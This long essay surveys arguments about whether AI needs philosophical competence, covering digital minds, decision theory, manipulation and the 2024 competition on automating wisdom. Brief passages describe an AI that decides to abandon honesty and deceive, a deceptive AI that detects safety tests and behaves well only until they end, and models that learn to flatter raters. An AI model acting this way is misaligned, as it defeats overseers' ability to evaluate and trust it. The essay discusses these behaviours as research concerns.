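A digital mind would be a computer system with experiences or interests of its own. A mind running on silicon is unfamiliar, but if it can suffer, its suffering might matter as much as an animal's. Whether it can suffer, and how much that matters, affects whether people may own, copy or delete such systems, and perhaps one day whether the systems may vote.

Either mistake could last. If people wrongly deny that the systems have feelings, an economy may come to depend on their labor, and no measurement would force the owners to change their minds. Owners could also train the systems to say they feel nothing, which would remove some of the evidence most likely to persuade the public. If people wrongly grant that the systems have feelings, politics could make the mistake hard to reverse. Suppose a country with 50 million human voters gives the systems the vote, and companies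 then run 200 million of them. The systems would hold 80 percent of the votes, and humans who changed their minds couldn't repeal the law without the systems' support.

A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* describes a more extreme case. People decide that happiness is what they really value and send out probes that turn the whole universe into hedonium, hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. If they were wrong, nobody will ever find out, because the probes have converted their bodies too.

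A complete theory of consciousness can probably wait if people choose interim policies that are easy to change. A company could store a retired AI system instead of deleting it, and a legislature could ban cruelty to AI systems without letting them vote. These policies can't undo suffering that has already happened, so delay may still do great harm. But the harm would not be existential in Carlsmith's sense as long as humanity could still change course.

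### Agents who reason alike

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate or affect one another. Each does something the other values because it expects the other to reason in a similar way and do the same. In theory, civilizations too far apart to ever exchange a signal could trade like this.

A small game shows what is at issue. Two copies of a program sit in separate rooms, and each can either keep $1 or send the other copy $3. Causal decision theory judges an action by what it causes. It recommends keeping the dollar, since that leaves a copy $1 richer whatever the other one does. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what the agent should expect on learning that it had taken it. If p is the probability that both copies choose alike, sending is worth 3p and keeping is worth 1 + 3(1 − p), so sending is better when

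3p > 4 − 3p, or p > 2/3.

Two copies that follow causal decision theory get $1 each, while two that follow evidential decision theory and are confident that they are similar get $3 each. Someone who rejects evidential reasoning will say the second pair were just lucky in their partners.

The choice of decision theory could affect how AI systems bargain, which threats they give in to, and how many resources a civilization devotes to the values of strangers. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that AIs with the wrong approach to decision theory could cause catastrophes in conflicts and negotiations.

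Such an error could last because agents make commitments. DiGiovanni gives the example of Alice, who is bargaining with Bob and, worried about conflict, commits to accepting any offer above 20 percent. If they are dividing $100 and Bob learns of this, he will offer $21. Alice had not thought of a policy proposed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, accepting unfair offers only some of the time. If she accepted $21 only 63 percent of the time, Bob would get slightly less on average than the $50 he could get from an equal split, so he would have no reason to make the unfair offer. She would have preferred this policy, but commitments are hard to withdraw, which is part of why they influence other people.

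Alice could have promised instead to do whatever a wiser version of herself would have wanted. DiGiovanni thinks commitments should be open to revision in roughly this way, but warns that the definition of "wiser" can cause the same problem. An AI might define "wiser" using the theory of probability it currently accepts, and still be bound by that theory after rejecting it.

Nobody needs to trade with distant civilizations this century, so most questions in decision theory can wait if powerful agents avoid making binding commitments in the meantime. That may be hard to ensure, because an agent can gain an advantage by committing before its rivals do.

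### Manipulation, and why an AI can't always ask

Carlsmith's main example is the concept of manipulation. He thinks people care a great deal, on reflection, about whether others are persuading or manipulating them, so it would be an existential catastrophe if AIs systematically manipulated humanity. Direct brainwashing is clearly manipulation, but philosophers have no developed account of cases like emotional rhetoric. Human experience may not help much either, because advanced AIs could predict and control people's responses far better than parents can with children or advertisers with consumers.

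An AI that wanted to avoid manipulating people might ask them what they consider acceptable. According to Carlsmith, this can fail if the AI is planning an interaction that involves a million bots and a data structure too complex to explain to a human, if there is no time to ask, or if the way the AI asks determines the answer.

The last problem can arise in ordinary settings. Suppose a minister asks an AI adviser about a treaty, and the adviser predicts that she will sign if she hears the benefits first and refuse if she hears the risks first. The adviser could ask her which order is fairer, but it can also predict how her answer will depend on the wording of the question. It has to rely on some idea of fair presentation, and she can't supply that idea without the adviser influencing her.

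A mistake about manipulation can last because it distorts the judgment of the people who would need to notice it. It is also more urgent than the other cases. Carlsmith thinks decisions about space colonization might wait until better AIs can help with them. But the AIs that help researchers with this preparatory work will probably be able to manipulate them, so people need a good enough account of manipulation before relying on these AIs.

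### Dai's argument from philosophical difficulty

Wei Dai thinks the difficulty of philosophy makes AI riskier in general. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai (2019) claims that a good long-term future requires right answers to many hard philosophical questions, even if everything else about AI goes well. He had thought of three ways this might happen, and others had since suggested two more.

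1. People solve the important problems first and program the solutions into AI.
2. People solve metaphilosophy, which means coming to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into AI.
3. AI learns to do philosophy from humans or from simulations of them.
4. Humanity stops technological progress after AI but before space colonization, and holds a long reflection.
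5. AIs obey their users, and enough users care about philosophy. The AIs keep those users safe, with a fair share of the universe, until they have found the answers.

Dai thinks competition, poor coordination and human weakness make it hard to follow any of these routes without something going wrong. But even if each of the five routes had only a 15 percent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.85^5, or about 56 percent. Dai's argument is stronger if the routes tend to fail together, as they may. For example, a race between AI companies would make it harder to stop technological progress and leave less time for metaphilosophy.

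A commenter on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* objects that a list of the only possible routes may just show a lack of imagination. He mentions quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electric charge. Soviet physicists rejected its approach for years over a mathematical inconsistency that nobody has removed yet, but the theory became the most precise in physics. Perhaps people can also make AI safe enough without resolving its philosophical foundations. The comparison is encouraging, but physicists could trust an inconsistent theory because its predictions matched their measurements, and nobody can measure whether a society has understood manipulation correctly.

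Another commenter asks whether a pretty good future requires solving these problems, or only the best possible future does. Dai concedes there is a significant chance that people will get lucky. For instance, it may be impossible to influence universes larger than our own, so nobody would lose anything by failing to work out how. But he does not think people trying to reduce existential risk should count on luck. The commenter accepts this as a reason to put more effort into philosophy, but not as proof that humanity is otherwise doomed, which seems a fair reading.

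The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah is most optimistic about the fifth route. He expects that overseers who care about philosophy will watch for changes in their own values, and that a cautious, obedient AI could help them. Dai replies that companies competing for customers will build AIs that obey ordinary users, who may be careless. If the AIs obeyed a few overseers instead, the power would probably corrupt them. An AI may also need to ask its overseers many questions, some of which could corrupt whoever answers them. Shah suggests that the AI could hold back those questions until it and the overseers have worked out a theory of how values become corrupted. Dai doubts that AI will help much with this, because working out what counts as good reasoning about values is a philosophical problem.

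They also disagree about how AI will affect the pace of philosophy. Suppose AI makes technology advance ten times as fast and philosophy five times as fast. A decade would then bring a century of technological progress but only fifty years of philosophical progress, so people would have to decide how to use the new inventions with relatively less understanding. Dai expects a gap like this because the market rewards technical ability. Shah guesses, without much confidence, that the gap might narrow, since humans are only just capable of philosophy and an AI could have more room to improve on them.

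Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, a 2026 interview with Dai, discusses whether AI's philosophical and strategic competence is bound to lag dangerously behind its ability in coding, mathematics and science.

Dai also thinks the problem is likely to go unnoticed. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can easily understand it. They are unlikely to release an AI while they can see a serious unsolved problem, but they may well release one with a problem they can't see. Solving a legible problem can therefore do harm by bringing the release forward. Dai concludes that making illegible problems legible is more important than working directly on either kind.

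Dai's 2025 list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, includes AI's need for philosophical competence. He ends it by suggesting that decision-makers should at least recognize that there are probably important problems neither they nor their advisers can see. This is good advice for anyone about to do something irreversible. But there will always be problems that nobody can see, so a government can't use this advice alone to decide when it may proceed.

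### Why early attitudes may last

In 2025, DiGiovanni gave a narrower reason for doubting that people can leave all of this to future AIs. He uses "wisdom concepts" for concepts on which people's views help determine what counts as a catastrophic mistake, but nobody can clearly verify which view is correct. Examples include what makes a belief rational and which decision theory to follow.

He illustrates the difficulty with a dialogue between two copies of an AI that excels at every task with objective feedback. They are considering acausal trade, and one copy estimates a 0.213 chance that some distant superintelligences reason as it does. When the other asks why, the first replies that its methods have produced accurate forecasts in many situations. The second asks why that is a reason to trust them in this one. They decide to go by an idealized version of what their developers thought,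 then realize that they don't know what "idealized" means.

An AI must start with some attitude toward such questions, and that attitude affects which arguments it finds convincing and how it designs its successors. Even if developers know that an AI is excellent at mathematics and has not tried to seize power, they can't infer that it thinks about rationality in a way they would endorse. If it doesn't, its successors could reason without error from a bad starting point.

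The foundation that was unsure about gene synthesis shows how this could happen. An AI that insists on precise probabilities might recommend funding the project, while one that allows ranges would not rank the options. Neither AI could learn from later events that its standard was wrong, because a reasonable bet can still end in disaster. Each would also evaluate the other's method using its own.

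DiGiovanni leaves open how much of this people need to work out in advance. His argument depends on how firmly early attitudes persist, which is hard to know. Philosophers sometimes abandon their initial views because of an argument alone, and a capable AI might too. Researchers could get some evidence by giving similar systems different starting attitudes and checking whether their conclusions converge, though convergence would not prove them right.

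### Carlsmith's more moderate position

Carlsmith agrees that AIs need to be good at philosophy, but he thinks less depends on it. He says part of philosophy is working out how familiar concepts apply to unfamiliar cases. A philosopher might define knowledge as justified true belief, then consider a person who reads the right time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. The belief is justified and true, but few people would call it knowledge. The philosopher can revise the definition or, sometimes, decide that the intuition was wrong.

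AI researchers have a similar concern, called out-of-distribution generalization, about how a system that learned from one range of cases will behave outside it. A world with advanced AI will contain many new cases, and some of them may have no objectively correct answer. Carlsmith gives the example of whether medical experiments on pigs are acceptable. People could extend their existing morality to this question in several ways and may strongly prefer one of them, even if they can't describe how they would choose. So he writes about "human-like" philosophy instead of correct philosophy. Teaching it to an AI may be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching mathematics.

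Carlsmith has several reasons for thinking that an AI need not get its concepts exactly right. He does not want anyone to build an AI with unlimited power over the future, so its concepts only have to be good enough for the ways it will actually use them. An AI that follows a rule of honesty will meet fewer bizarre cases than one that tries to be as honest as possible. An AI with a slightly inhuman concept of honesty, which he calls "schmonesty," might still be honest whenever it mattered. The worst things an AI could do, such as killing everyone or lying about its motives, are easy to recognize as wrong without sophisticated philosophy.

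An AI that can recognize bad behavior won't necessarily avoid it. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that an AI committed to honesty might reflect further, decide that the commitment was misguided, and start deceiving people.

For this reason he separates two requirements, the capability to do the kind of philosophy humans would endorse on reflection and the disposition to actually do it. A superintelligent AI would know how humans would extend their concept of manipulation, much as a con artist knows what his victims would object to. Carlsmith therefore expects disposition to be the main problem, but he adds that capability still matters for earlier systems, since people may need their help before those systems are good enough at philosophy. This is close to Dai's worry about timing.

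Most of Carlsmith's proposals come from general work on AI safety. Developers could train AIs on excellent examples of human philosophy, preferably by people facing a real decision, and on related skills such as logic, law, forecasting and literature. They could have the best human judges evaluate the AIs' reasoning, since these judges can often recognize good reasoning they couldn't have produced, and then use AI to help them assess reasoning beyond human ability. Carlsmith also suggests letting AIs reflect on their values, and perhaps modify themselves, in a safely contained setting to see where this leads. Tools for inspecting an AI's internal workings could help people decide whether to trust its reasoning.

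He would do this work in stages. Developers would first build AIs that reliably do not go rogue and use them for tasks that don't require very human-like thinking. Those AIs could then help build more human-like ones, or find ways to leave the most sensitive questions to human minds, including software copies of human brains.

Human judges might reject a correct moral argument because its conclusion seems odd. A panel of judges from 1700, for example, might have failed an AI for concluding that slavery was wrong. A Forethought podcast episode raises the possibility that selecting against moral reasoning that seems "weird" to humans could lock in something mediocre.

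### Solving the problems, settling a procedure, or taking the next steps

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks people can solve all the important problems before they build advanced AI. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai describes moving from probability to decision theory to metaphilosophy because each subject seemed to depend on the next. He and others made some progress, but he considers the main problems in all three unsolved.

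Dai would like AI development to pause until people settle on a procedure for deliberating about values. In a comment on MacAskill's viatopia, Dai writes that the difficulties seem to require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy that shows the right way to deliberate about values and is so convincing that everyone agrees with it. But universal agreement is a poor sign of success, because a superhuman manipulator could also produce an argument that convinces everyone. To tell the difference, people would already need part of the understanding that the breakthrough was meant to provide. They may still manage it, since mathematicians could recognize good proofs long before they had a formal theory of proof.

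DiGiovanni asks only that the first AIs people defer to on these questions start with attitudes that people would endorse. He does not ask for a complete procedure.

Carlsmith thinks people need to take the next few steps well without knowing the whole path, as they have always had to. He doesn't think they must solve the problems now, or know in advance how they would solve them. In an earlier interview, 80,000 Hours' *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion*, he similarly suggested putting future generations in a better position to answer these questions, once they have more time and know more.

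Carlsmith's position is the most practical, because researchers can act on it without first agreeing about the nature of philosophy. His appeal to history is weaker. Earlier generations could take bad steps and leave their descendants to correct them, but they had no machines that might enforce their mistakes for millions of years. Taking the next steps well must therefore include keeping them reversible, which requires some philosophy. For digital minds and decision theory, it may be enough to avoid permanent laws and binding commitments. For manipulation, people need at least a partial answer soon. Carlsmith says this himself, so he and DiGiovanni disagree less than their general statements suggest.

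### Whose philosophy

"Philosophy humans would endorse" may not refer to any single thing. Some people consider an emotional political advertisement fair and others consider it manipulative, and they might still disagree after years of reflection. Dai sees morality as partly a contest for status. In an essay he lists in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, he argues that such contests often exaggerate random parts of human values, with frightening results. If he is right, a method could be bad even if many humans endorse it.

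Carlsmith accepts that different people might endorse different philosophy, even on reflection. He compares the question "whose version of philosophy?" to the familiar question of whom an AI should be aligned to. Any attempt to steer an AI must be relative to some person or group, and many of the technical problems are the same whoever that is. He assumes only that it will be a human or a set of humans.

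This is a good answer to the objection that the research makes no sense without a universal human philosophy, but it leaves open who should choose, and the wrong choice could be a lasting mistake. If one company's AI advises most of the world, its view of emotional advertising will influence what the next generation considers manipulative, and later surveys may then seem to confirm that view.

Choosing one person would not remove the ambiguity. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* notes that reflection depends on the order in which someone learns things, so a person who reads Western philosophy before Eastern philosophy may end up with different values than if they had read Eastern philosophy first. Another commenter replies that nobody has "true values" to discover, and that choosing how to reflect is partly choosing who to become. On that view, developers who want an AI to reason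 as a particular person would have to make some of that person's choices for them.

One critic of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* doubts that there is a correct way to do philosophy and thinks people may just be making up methods based on their assumptions and surroundings. Another reader replies that this would make work on metaphilosophy more important. Capable AIs might discover a correct method without help, but if there isn't one, people have to decide which methods they endorse before they hand the questions over to AIs. Carlsmith suspects that much of ethics is contingent in this way, so he has more reason than most to want some of these decisions made early.

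It may be safer not to choose a single method. The commenter who described the hedonium probes thinks a major source of moral progress has been a network of people with different blind spots who point out one another's errors, and warns in *The Long (Self-)Correction* that this network will suffer if a few AI systems do most of society's thinking. Several groups could each train AIs on their own ways of reasoning and let the AIs criticize one another. This would work only if the groups stayed independent, and people who can choose their advisers may prefer ones that agree with them.

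## The 2024 essay competition and its practical proposals for automation

Dai worries that AI will speed up technology more than philosophy, and a similar worry led Owen Cotton-Barratt and AI Impacts to hold their 2024 competition. In *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) expected advanced AI to create many new situations where people would have to make high-stakes decisions with little experience. He thought that good human thinking would help, but that at some point the results would probably depend on how good, reliable and widespread automated thinking had become. He feared that people would learn to automate smart actions sooner than wise ones.

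### Four kinds of error

Cotton-Barratt listed four kinds of error that better automated thinking might prevent. People may act unwisely, in ways that others could have predicted and that they later regret. For example, a government might hand its air defenses to an untested AI system because a rival had done so. People may also make philosophical errors, such as misjudging whether AI systems are conscious or deserve rights. An AI agent may act unwisely, as in his example of a system that wipes out humanity and later regrets it. Finally, superintelligent AIs that effectively run the world may make philosophical errors. They could make a very large mistake by engaging in acausal trade if it makes no sense, or by refusing to if it does.

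He did not say which threat worried him most, because he thought the subject had not been explored enough to guess confidently. But the threats need different remedies. A trusted AI adviser could help officials avoid their own mistakes, but it would not stop an AI agent that acts without consulting anyone.

Cotton-Barratt's answer to the objection that making AI wiser is just making it more capable begins with "Maybe!" He accepts that wisdom is a capability and that a very wise system would probably need stronger general abilities than the AI of 2024 had. But two equally intelligent systems could differ in wisdom, so he sees this partly as a problem of differential technological development, where the order of progress matters. This answer is reasonable, but it doesn't cover every project described as making AI wiser. A training method that improved judgment a little and general planning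 a lot would widen the gap between capability and wisdom that he wants to close.

### The entries and the judges

AI Impacts received 90 entries, only one of which was obviously just the work of a language model. The $25,000 prize fund was to include a first prize of $10,000, but the judges agreed more about which four entries were best than about their order, so they divided $20,000 among the four according to their average views. Laine received $7,000 for his essays on stored results and fresh search, and Ruthenis $6,000 for his account of wisdom and philosophy. Chris Leong received $4,000 for two essays on training wise AI, and Gabriel Recchia $3,000 for one on datasets. Ten runners-up, including Delaney, received $500 each.

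The judges were Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit; Linh Chi Nguyen, who works on the decision theories of AI systems; and the philosophers Bradford Saad and David Manley. Dai was also going to be a judge but withdrew because of timing problems.

Manley points out two reasons people might want to automate philosophy or wisdom. One is to improve human thinking, which doesn't require the AI itself to be wise. The other is to have AI that is wise and reaches philosophical conclusions for them. The entrants' practical suggestions for improving human thinking impressed him. He came away more optimistic that people could build wise AI, but hesitant about whether they should.

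### Maps of what philosophers have argued

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell proposed PhilAI, an AI system that would map every paper in the philosophy database PhilPapers according to what it contributes and which papers it cites. The map would show the main disagreements and unanswered objections. Chappell hopes philosophers would then earn esteem for filling real gaps in the literature rather than for whatever journal referees will accept. He also proposes that they publish their work first and have it reviewed afterward.

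Another runner-up, Noichl, had already built a small version, a pilot map of 1,025 articles on the philosophy of AI, which he describes in *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*. He first used a program to find phrases that might name a philosophical position. The language model GPT-4o then identified the positions in each article, took a definition of each from the text, scored the author's attitude from −1 (against) to 1 (in favor), and recorded the passage that made this attitude clear. This gave him 6,059 distinct positions.

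Noichl placed articles near each other if they covered similar topics and took similar positions. Articles on the same topic therefore separated into opposing groups. For example, articles that accept the Chinese room argument formed a separate group from those that reject it. The argument holds that a computer could follow rules for producing Chinese sentences without understanding any of them.

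The layout looked sensible to Noichl, but a count of how often GPT-4o misread an author would have been stronger evidence. He found almost six distinct positions per article, which suggests that many were different names for the same view or appeared in only one article. A reader who doubts a score can at least look up the passage behind it.

Noichl chose mapping because he doubted that the language models of 2024 could produce interesting philosophy themselves. When he set several of them to debate one another, they mostly repeated commonplaces. He also complained that they could not reliably tell him which European countries begin with Q, though a newer model that proofread his essay correctly noted that there are none. Noichl had already remarked that people who predict what AI will never do often have to correct themselves publicly within months. He based his proposal only on what existing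 systems could reliably do, so the case for maps does not depend on his doubts about the models.

Saad liked both entries because they improve how information flows through philosophy without needing a theoretical breakthrough. Nguyen thought Chappell's ideas would improve philosophy but were not the most relevant to making the arrival of advanced AI go well. Nguyen seems right about academic philosophy as a whole, but a government could use a map of the arguments about digital minds or nanotechnology to see which objections to its plan remain unanswered.

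Maps are less useful for finding an assumption that everyone shares. A map of eighteenth-century chemistry would have included a dispute about whether phlogiston had negative weight, but it might have left out the belief that burning releases phlogiston, because few authors would have bothered to argue for it.

### Advisers that answer a better question

To improve the advice that governments receive, Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley recommend AI systems that answer the questions people "should have asked, not just the ones they did." For example, an American official in October 1962 might have asked such a system how many troops an invasion of Cuba would need. A useful answer would have included the question of whether the Soviet forces there had nuclear weapons to use against the invaders.

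As AI Impacts summarizes the proposal, institutions that advise governments, such as the research organization RAND, would start building these systems now and expand them as they collect data and as AI improves. The systems might at first summarize what human experts think, later guide and reframe the experts' discussions, and eventually largely replace the experts as the source of advice on a topic.

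The plan assumes that developers will gradually fix several faults in AI, including made-up facts, systematic bias, weak general reasoning and false accounts of how a system reached its answer. Nguyen agreed that governments should use cheap tools to improve their decisions and liked that the proposal considered what data is available, but did not think it was very novel, or concrete enough to make it much easier to carry out.

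Letting an adviser change the question is also risky, because whoever chooses the question has a lot of influence over the answer. An adviser could steer a minister away from an option by always finding something more important to discuss. The system would be safer if it also answered the original question and gave reasons for treating another one as more important. Human experts could check those reasons while they still led the discussion, but this would become harder if the AI had largely replaced them.

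### Datasets for finding errors

In *Should we just be building more datasets?*, Recchia proposes collecting examples of the skills that help people avoid large errors, then using them to train and test AI. These skills include noticing false statements and noticing arguments that mislead without saying anything false, for instance by leaving out inconvenient facts. Another is seeing that a plan will harm people it doesn't mention. Recchia imagines a business plan that involves buying a large amount of a rare mineral. The purchase sounds reasonable until someone realizes that it would use up nearly all of the world's supply, which certain cancer treatments need.

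He also wants AI to recognize when small errors have added up, even if it can't tell where they are. This skill is the closest to the competition's definition of wisdom, which includes the example of a plan whose steps each look sensible. If an argument has 20 steps and each is independently 97 percent likely to be sound, the chance that all are sound is only about 54 percent. Checking the result can sometimes reveal that something went wrong. A student who solves an equation for x can substitute the answer back in, and if the two sides differ, there is a mistake somewhere.

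Recchia accepts that general methods with more computing power usually beat specialized tricks in the end. But he argues that a general method combined with the right tricks can still do better for a while, which may be enough to help people supervise AI during a dangerous period. He most wants to know whether a model that learns to find errors in several fields gets better at finding them in others. He suspects that skill in mathematics and logic might not carry over to hard problems in philosophy or economics.

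Nguyen thought the idea was promising but not very original, and noted that Recchia had not analyzed whether more training data would improve wisdom. Saad thought this kind of work was sensible, fairly straightforward, and more worth encouraging than further attempts at theoretical insight. He added that philosophers could already help build the datasets.

Recchia was already building some when he wrote the essay, and these appear to have been released later as *FindTheFlaws*. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains correct and flawed solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the invented language Lojban, with expert notes on the errors. Open Philanthropy and the Good Ventures Foundation supported the project. The researchers asked eight language models from 2024 and 2025 whether each solution was flawed and, if so, where the error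 was.

The best model identified the actual error in 80 percent of the flawed medical answers, compared with 34 percent for a single clinician, though a panel of clinicians might have done better. The models had much more trouble with a set of arguments with correct conclusions about whether a computer program worked but faulty reasoning. The best model found the fault 40 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for human experts, who often disagreed with one another. Missing such faults is a serious weakness in an adviser, because a planner who is right for a bad reason may rely on the same reason next time and be wrong.

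Recchia and colleagues used a version of Claude Sonnet, one of the models they were testing, to judge whether the answers matched the experts' notes. Using this model as the judge may have favored some styles of explanation. They did not train new models, so the experiments don't show whether practice in one field improves error detection in another. The datasets also don't cover philosophy, one of the fields where Recchia most doubted that the skill would carry over.

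He admits that the same skills would be dangerous if an AI or a person with bad aims had them. He argues that if a little extra training can bring out an ability, the model already has it in some form, so much of the risk already exists. He would be more worried if a dataset about accumulated errors greatly improved a model's general planning.

### Four ways to train a wise adviser

Leong, in *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, compares four methods. He warns that his ratings are quick judgments.

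| Approach | What developers would do | Attraction | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | Train separate models to imitate several wise people | People can check whether the imitation is accurate | It needs a lot of good data, and perhaps the person's help |
| Direct | Train one model on human examples and ratings of wise answers | It is powerful and uses standard methods | It may reward answers that only seem wise |
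| Principled | Work out what wisdom is, then train a model to follow the principles | It would give coherent advice if it succeeded | The task is probably too big to finish |
| Scattergun | Train a model to choose sayings and stories from a fixed collection | The model has less room to mislead anyone | It gives little help in applying the sayings |

Leong prefers imitation, partly because people can test it. To find out whether a wise person would say something, developers can ask that person. If the person is dead, they can keep some of that person's writings out of the training data and see whether the model predicts them. Finding out whether advice is wise, however, may take years and do harm. Leong also expects users to trust imitations less blindly, since the imitated advisers would often disagree.

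Leong's main objection to the direct approach is that human ratings are a poor measure of wisdom. A model can learn to flatter its raters. A vague answer can also get a high rating from someone who reads good sense into it, then mislead a user who interprets it differently. Combining the views of many raters can also turn good principles into bad advice. In Leong's example, Warren Buffett might give wise advice on becoming wealthy and the Dalai Lama on spiritual development, but a mixture of their advice might not help anyone pursuing either goal.

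The tests measure only how accurately a model imitates someone, so its advice can be no better than the choice of people to imitate. Leong replies that the direct approach involves an equally subjective choice but makes it less obvious. Different groups could also choose different people, which would help preserve the variety of blind spots that Dai's commenter valued. A harder problem is that a thinker's writings show only how they reasoned about situations they knew. Leong hopes the model will also learn how a well-chosen person handles unfamiliar questions, but the test on withheld writings can't show whether it will. Living people can at least answer new questions and correct the model.

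He originally submitted one long essay that argued mainly for imitation. After feedback from the judges, he split it in two and put less emphasis on imitation. Nguyen still found his overview of the options more valuable than his case for imitation, and suspected that his bullet points hid gaps in the argument. Saad praised how thoroughly he had considered the obstacles to each approach.

### A wisdom explosion

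In an intelligence explosion, AI repeatedly improves its own intelligence until it far exceeds human ability. Leong's *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion* suggests that AI companies might do better to aim for a similar process with wisdom. A single machine, a group of people and AI systems, or several cooperating organizations could use the wisdom they had to acquire more.

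Leong thinks this could work because wise people are better at recognizing good advice and seeing which assumptions to question. He also thinks it would be safer than an intelligence explosion. The wisest people aren't all exceptionally intelligent, so fairly weak AI models might be enough. Reckless groups would be less interested in wisdom and worse at building it, and if they did acquire it, they might realize that they had been foolish.

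He supposes that a group needs some minimum level of wisdom to start the process. A simple model, which is not his, shows why. Suppose half the advice a group hears would make it wiser and half would make it equally less wise, and that the group judges each piece correctly with probability p. Of the advice it accepts, a share p is good, so the average effect is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is positive if p is above 50 percent. If becoming wiser also raises p, a group that starts above this level will tend to keep improving, and one that starts below it will tend to keep getting worse. If only a quarter of the advice is good, p has to be above 75 percent. Questions without precedent probably attract more bad advice than familiar ones, so the minimum may be highest for the decisions that matter most.

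Leong thinks the minimum may not be very high, and that a group mostly needs to avoid being so ideological that it can't escape its own assumptions. But a group that falls short may not realize it, because it evaluates its progress with the same poor judgment, and ideological people seldom recognize that they are ideological.

He also acknowledges that intelligence is easier to train because developers can use problems with known answers. He notes that OpenAI's o1 model did better when it used more computation on each answer, which makes it less likely that weak models would be enough. He thinks the idea is worth investigating even if it turns out to be incoherent, since the attempt may reveal assumptions people didn't know they had.

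### Combining facts from different places

Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel want language models to get better at "cross-context deduction," which roughly means drawing a conclusion from premises found in different places. For instance, a model might read in one document that a country has banned a chemical and in another that a certain paint contains it. The model would have to work out that shops there can't legally sell the paint, without seeing the two documents together. According to AI Impacts, Popper and von Stengel argue that this is probably the hardest kind of inference for language models and is especially useful in philosophy. They suggest ways to test models on it and train them to do it better.

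Nguyen liked the general approach of picking a well-defined ability, asking whether people should want to improve it, and looking for ways to do so. But Nguyen guessed that success would do more harm than good, because the advance in dangerous capabilities would outweigh the benefit to philosophy. For example, an AI assistant with this ability could help a philosopher by connecting an argument in ethics with one in physics that nobody had thought to compare. A deceptive AI could use the same ability to combine what it had read about safety tests with details of its current conversation, conclude that researchers were testing it, and behave well until they finished.

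Manley doubted that the ability has much to do with philosophy in particular. Philosophers can usually present the same argument as a deduction from doubtful premises or as a probable inference from safer ones. He also thought Popper and von Stengel used "context" for two unrelated things. For a human, it means a subject or a source of information, while for a language model it means the text the model is processing. If he is right, the proposal could add to the risks that worry Nguyen without helping philosophy much.

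### Whether to work on theory or build things

In their closing remarks, the judges mostly favor practical work. Saad already expected big theoretical insights about automating philosophy to be extremely hard to reach, and the entries made him more confident of this. They also made him more optimistic about narrower theoretical questions and convinced him that theorists could do more on wisdom than he had thought. He would like experienced philosophers such as David Chalmers to work on the foundations with AI researchers, while non-philosophers and younger philosophers take on narrower or more applied projects. These could include tests of philosophical reasoning in AI and small demonstrations of philosophical mistakes that could cause a catastrophe if a more powerful system made them.

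Nguyen had reservations about the highly conceptual essays because they would take a long time to have any practical effect. But Laine and Ruthenis, whose essays were the most theoretical of the top four, received $13,000 of the $20,000. The judges were rewarding good ideas, and they thought Recchia's proposal, though useful, had few new ones.

Manley thinks the most pressing problem is making sure AI does what people want. He expects tools that support human reasoning to help with this, and is less optimistic that making AI wise would help. He makes an exception for systems that reason carefully about human values in a way people can follow.

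Stuhlmüller wants work in this area to improve the concepts, be soundly reasoned, and connect to experiments or working systems. He thought the essays averaged one to one and a half of these three qualities. He advises future researchers to take almost any of the essays and develop it where it is weakest.

Some entrants continued their own projects. Noichl planned to publish his map and its code as part of his doctorate at Utrecht University. Leong announced a project on his ideas at AI Safety Camp, a program where people form teams to do safety research. Recchia's datasets are the most substantial result, but he had already started on them, so they can't be credited entirely to the competition. The "Essays on Longtermism" competition, held in 2025, was about longtermism rather than automation.

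Stuhlmüller also noticed that the competition's announcement had raised excellent questions that none of the essays seemed to address directly. One was how officials and voters could trust wise advice from AI when it deserves their trust. Cotton-Barratt had suggested proofs, audits or a track record. An AI adviser could build a track record on ordinary policy within a few years, but a record of good advice about tax collection would not show that it understood digital minds.

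## Whether AI can be trusted on questions whose answers cannot be checked

Officials can track how well an AI's tax advice works because the treasury eventually finds out how much money came in. Developers rely on similar feedback when they train AI. They can test a program or check a proof, then reward the AI's successes and count them. They can't do this for an unverifiable question, meaning one whose answer nobody can check by observation, experiment or formal proof. For example, no test will show whether an AI is right to conclude that a future life matters as much as a present one.

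Crucial considerations often mix questions whose answers can be checked with questions whose answers cannot. Step 5 of Bostrom's nanotechnology ladder depends on whether institutions wait for a large project before they prepare for its dangers, which historians could investigate. *Astronomical Waste* depends on whether it is a loss when future people never come to exist, and historical research cannot settle that. Other answers come too late to use, since people might learn that a technology is fatal only when it kills them.

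Whether answers can be checked affects where people will let AI make decisions. In *Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), the introduction to a journal's special issue on business strategy, Felipe Csaszar and colleagues predict that AI will enter strategy where people can measure its performance, not where the reasoning is deepest. Algorithms took over much financial trading once their results were visibly better. The paper ranks strategic reasoning in four levels, from forecasting a trend to building a new model of what is possible. It separately ranks how much freedom a company gives an AI, from an analyst's to a chief executive's. Csaszar and colleagues expect this freedom to grow where feedback is frequent, mistakes can be contained, the goal is easy to specify, and someone is accountable. A decision about settling the galaxy meets none of these conditions.

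The prediction is about whether people will delegate questions to AI. An AI could be excellent at the deepest questions and still go unused because nobody could tell that it was. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. People might come to trust an AI because of its results in trading and medicine, then follow its advice on questions where those results are little evidence that its advice is good.

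### The case for optimism

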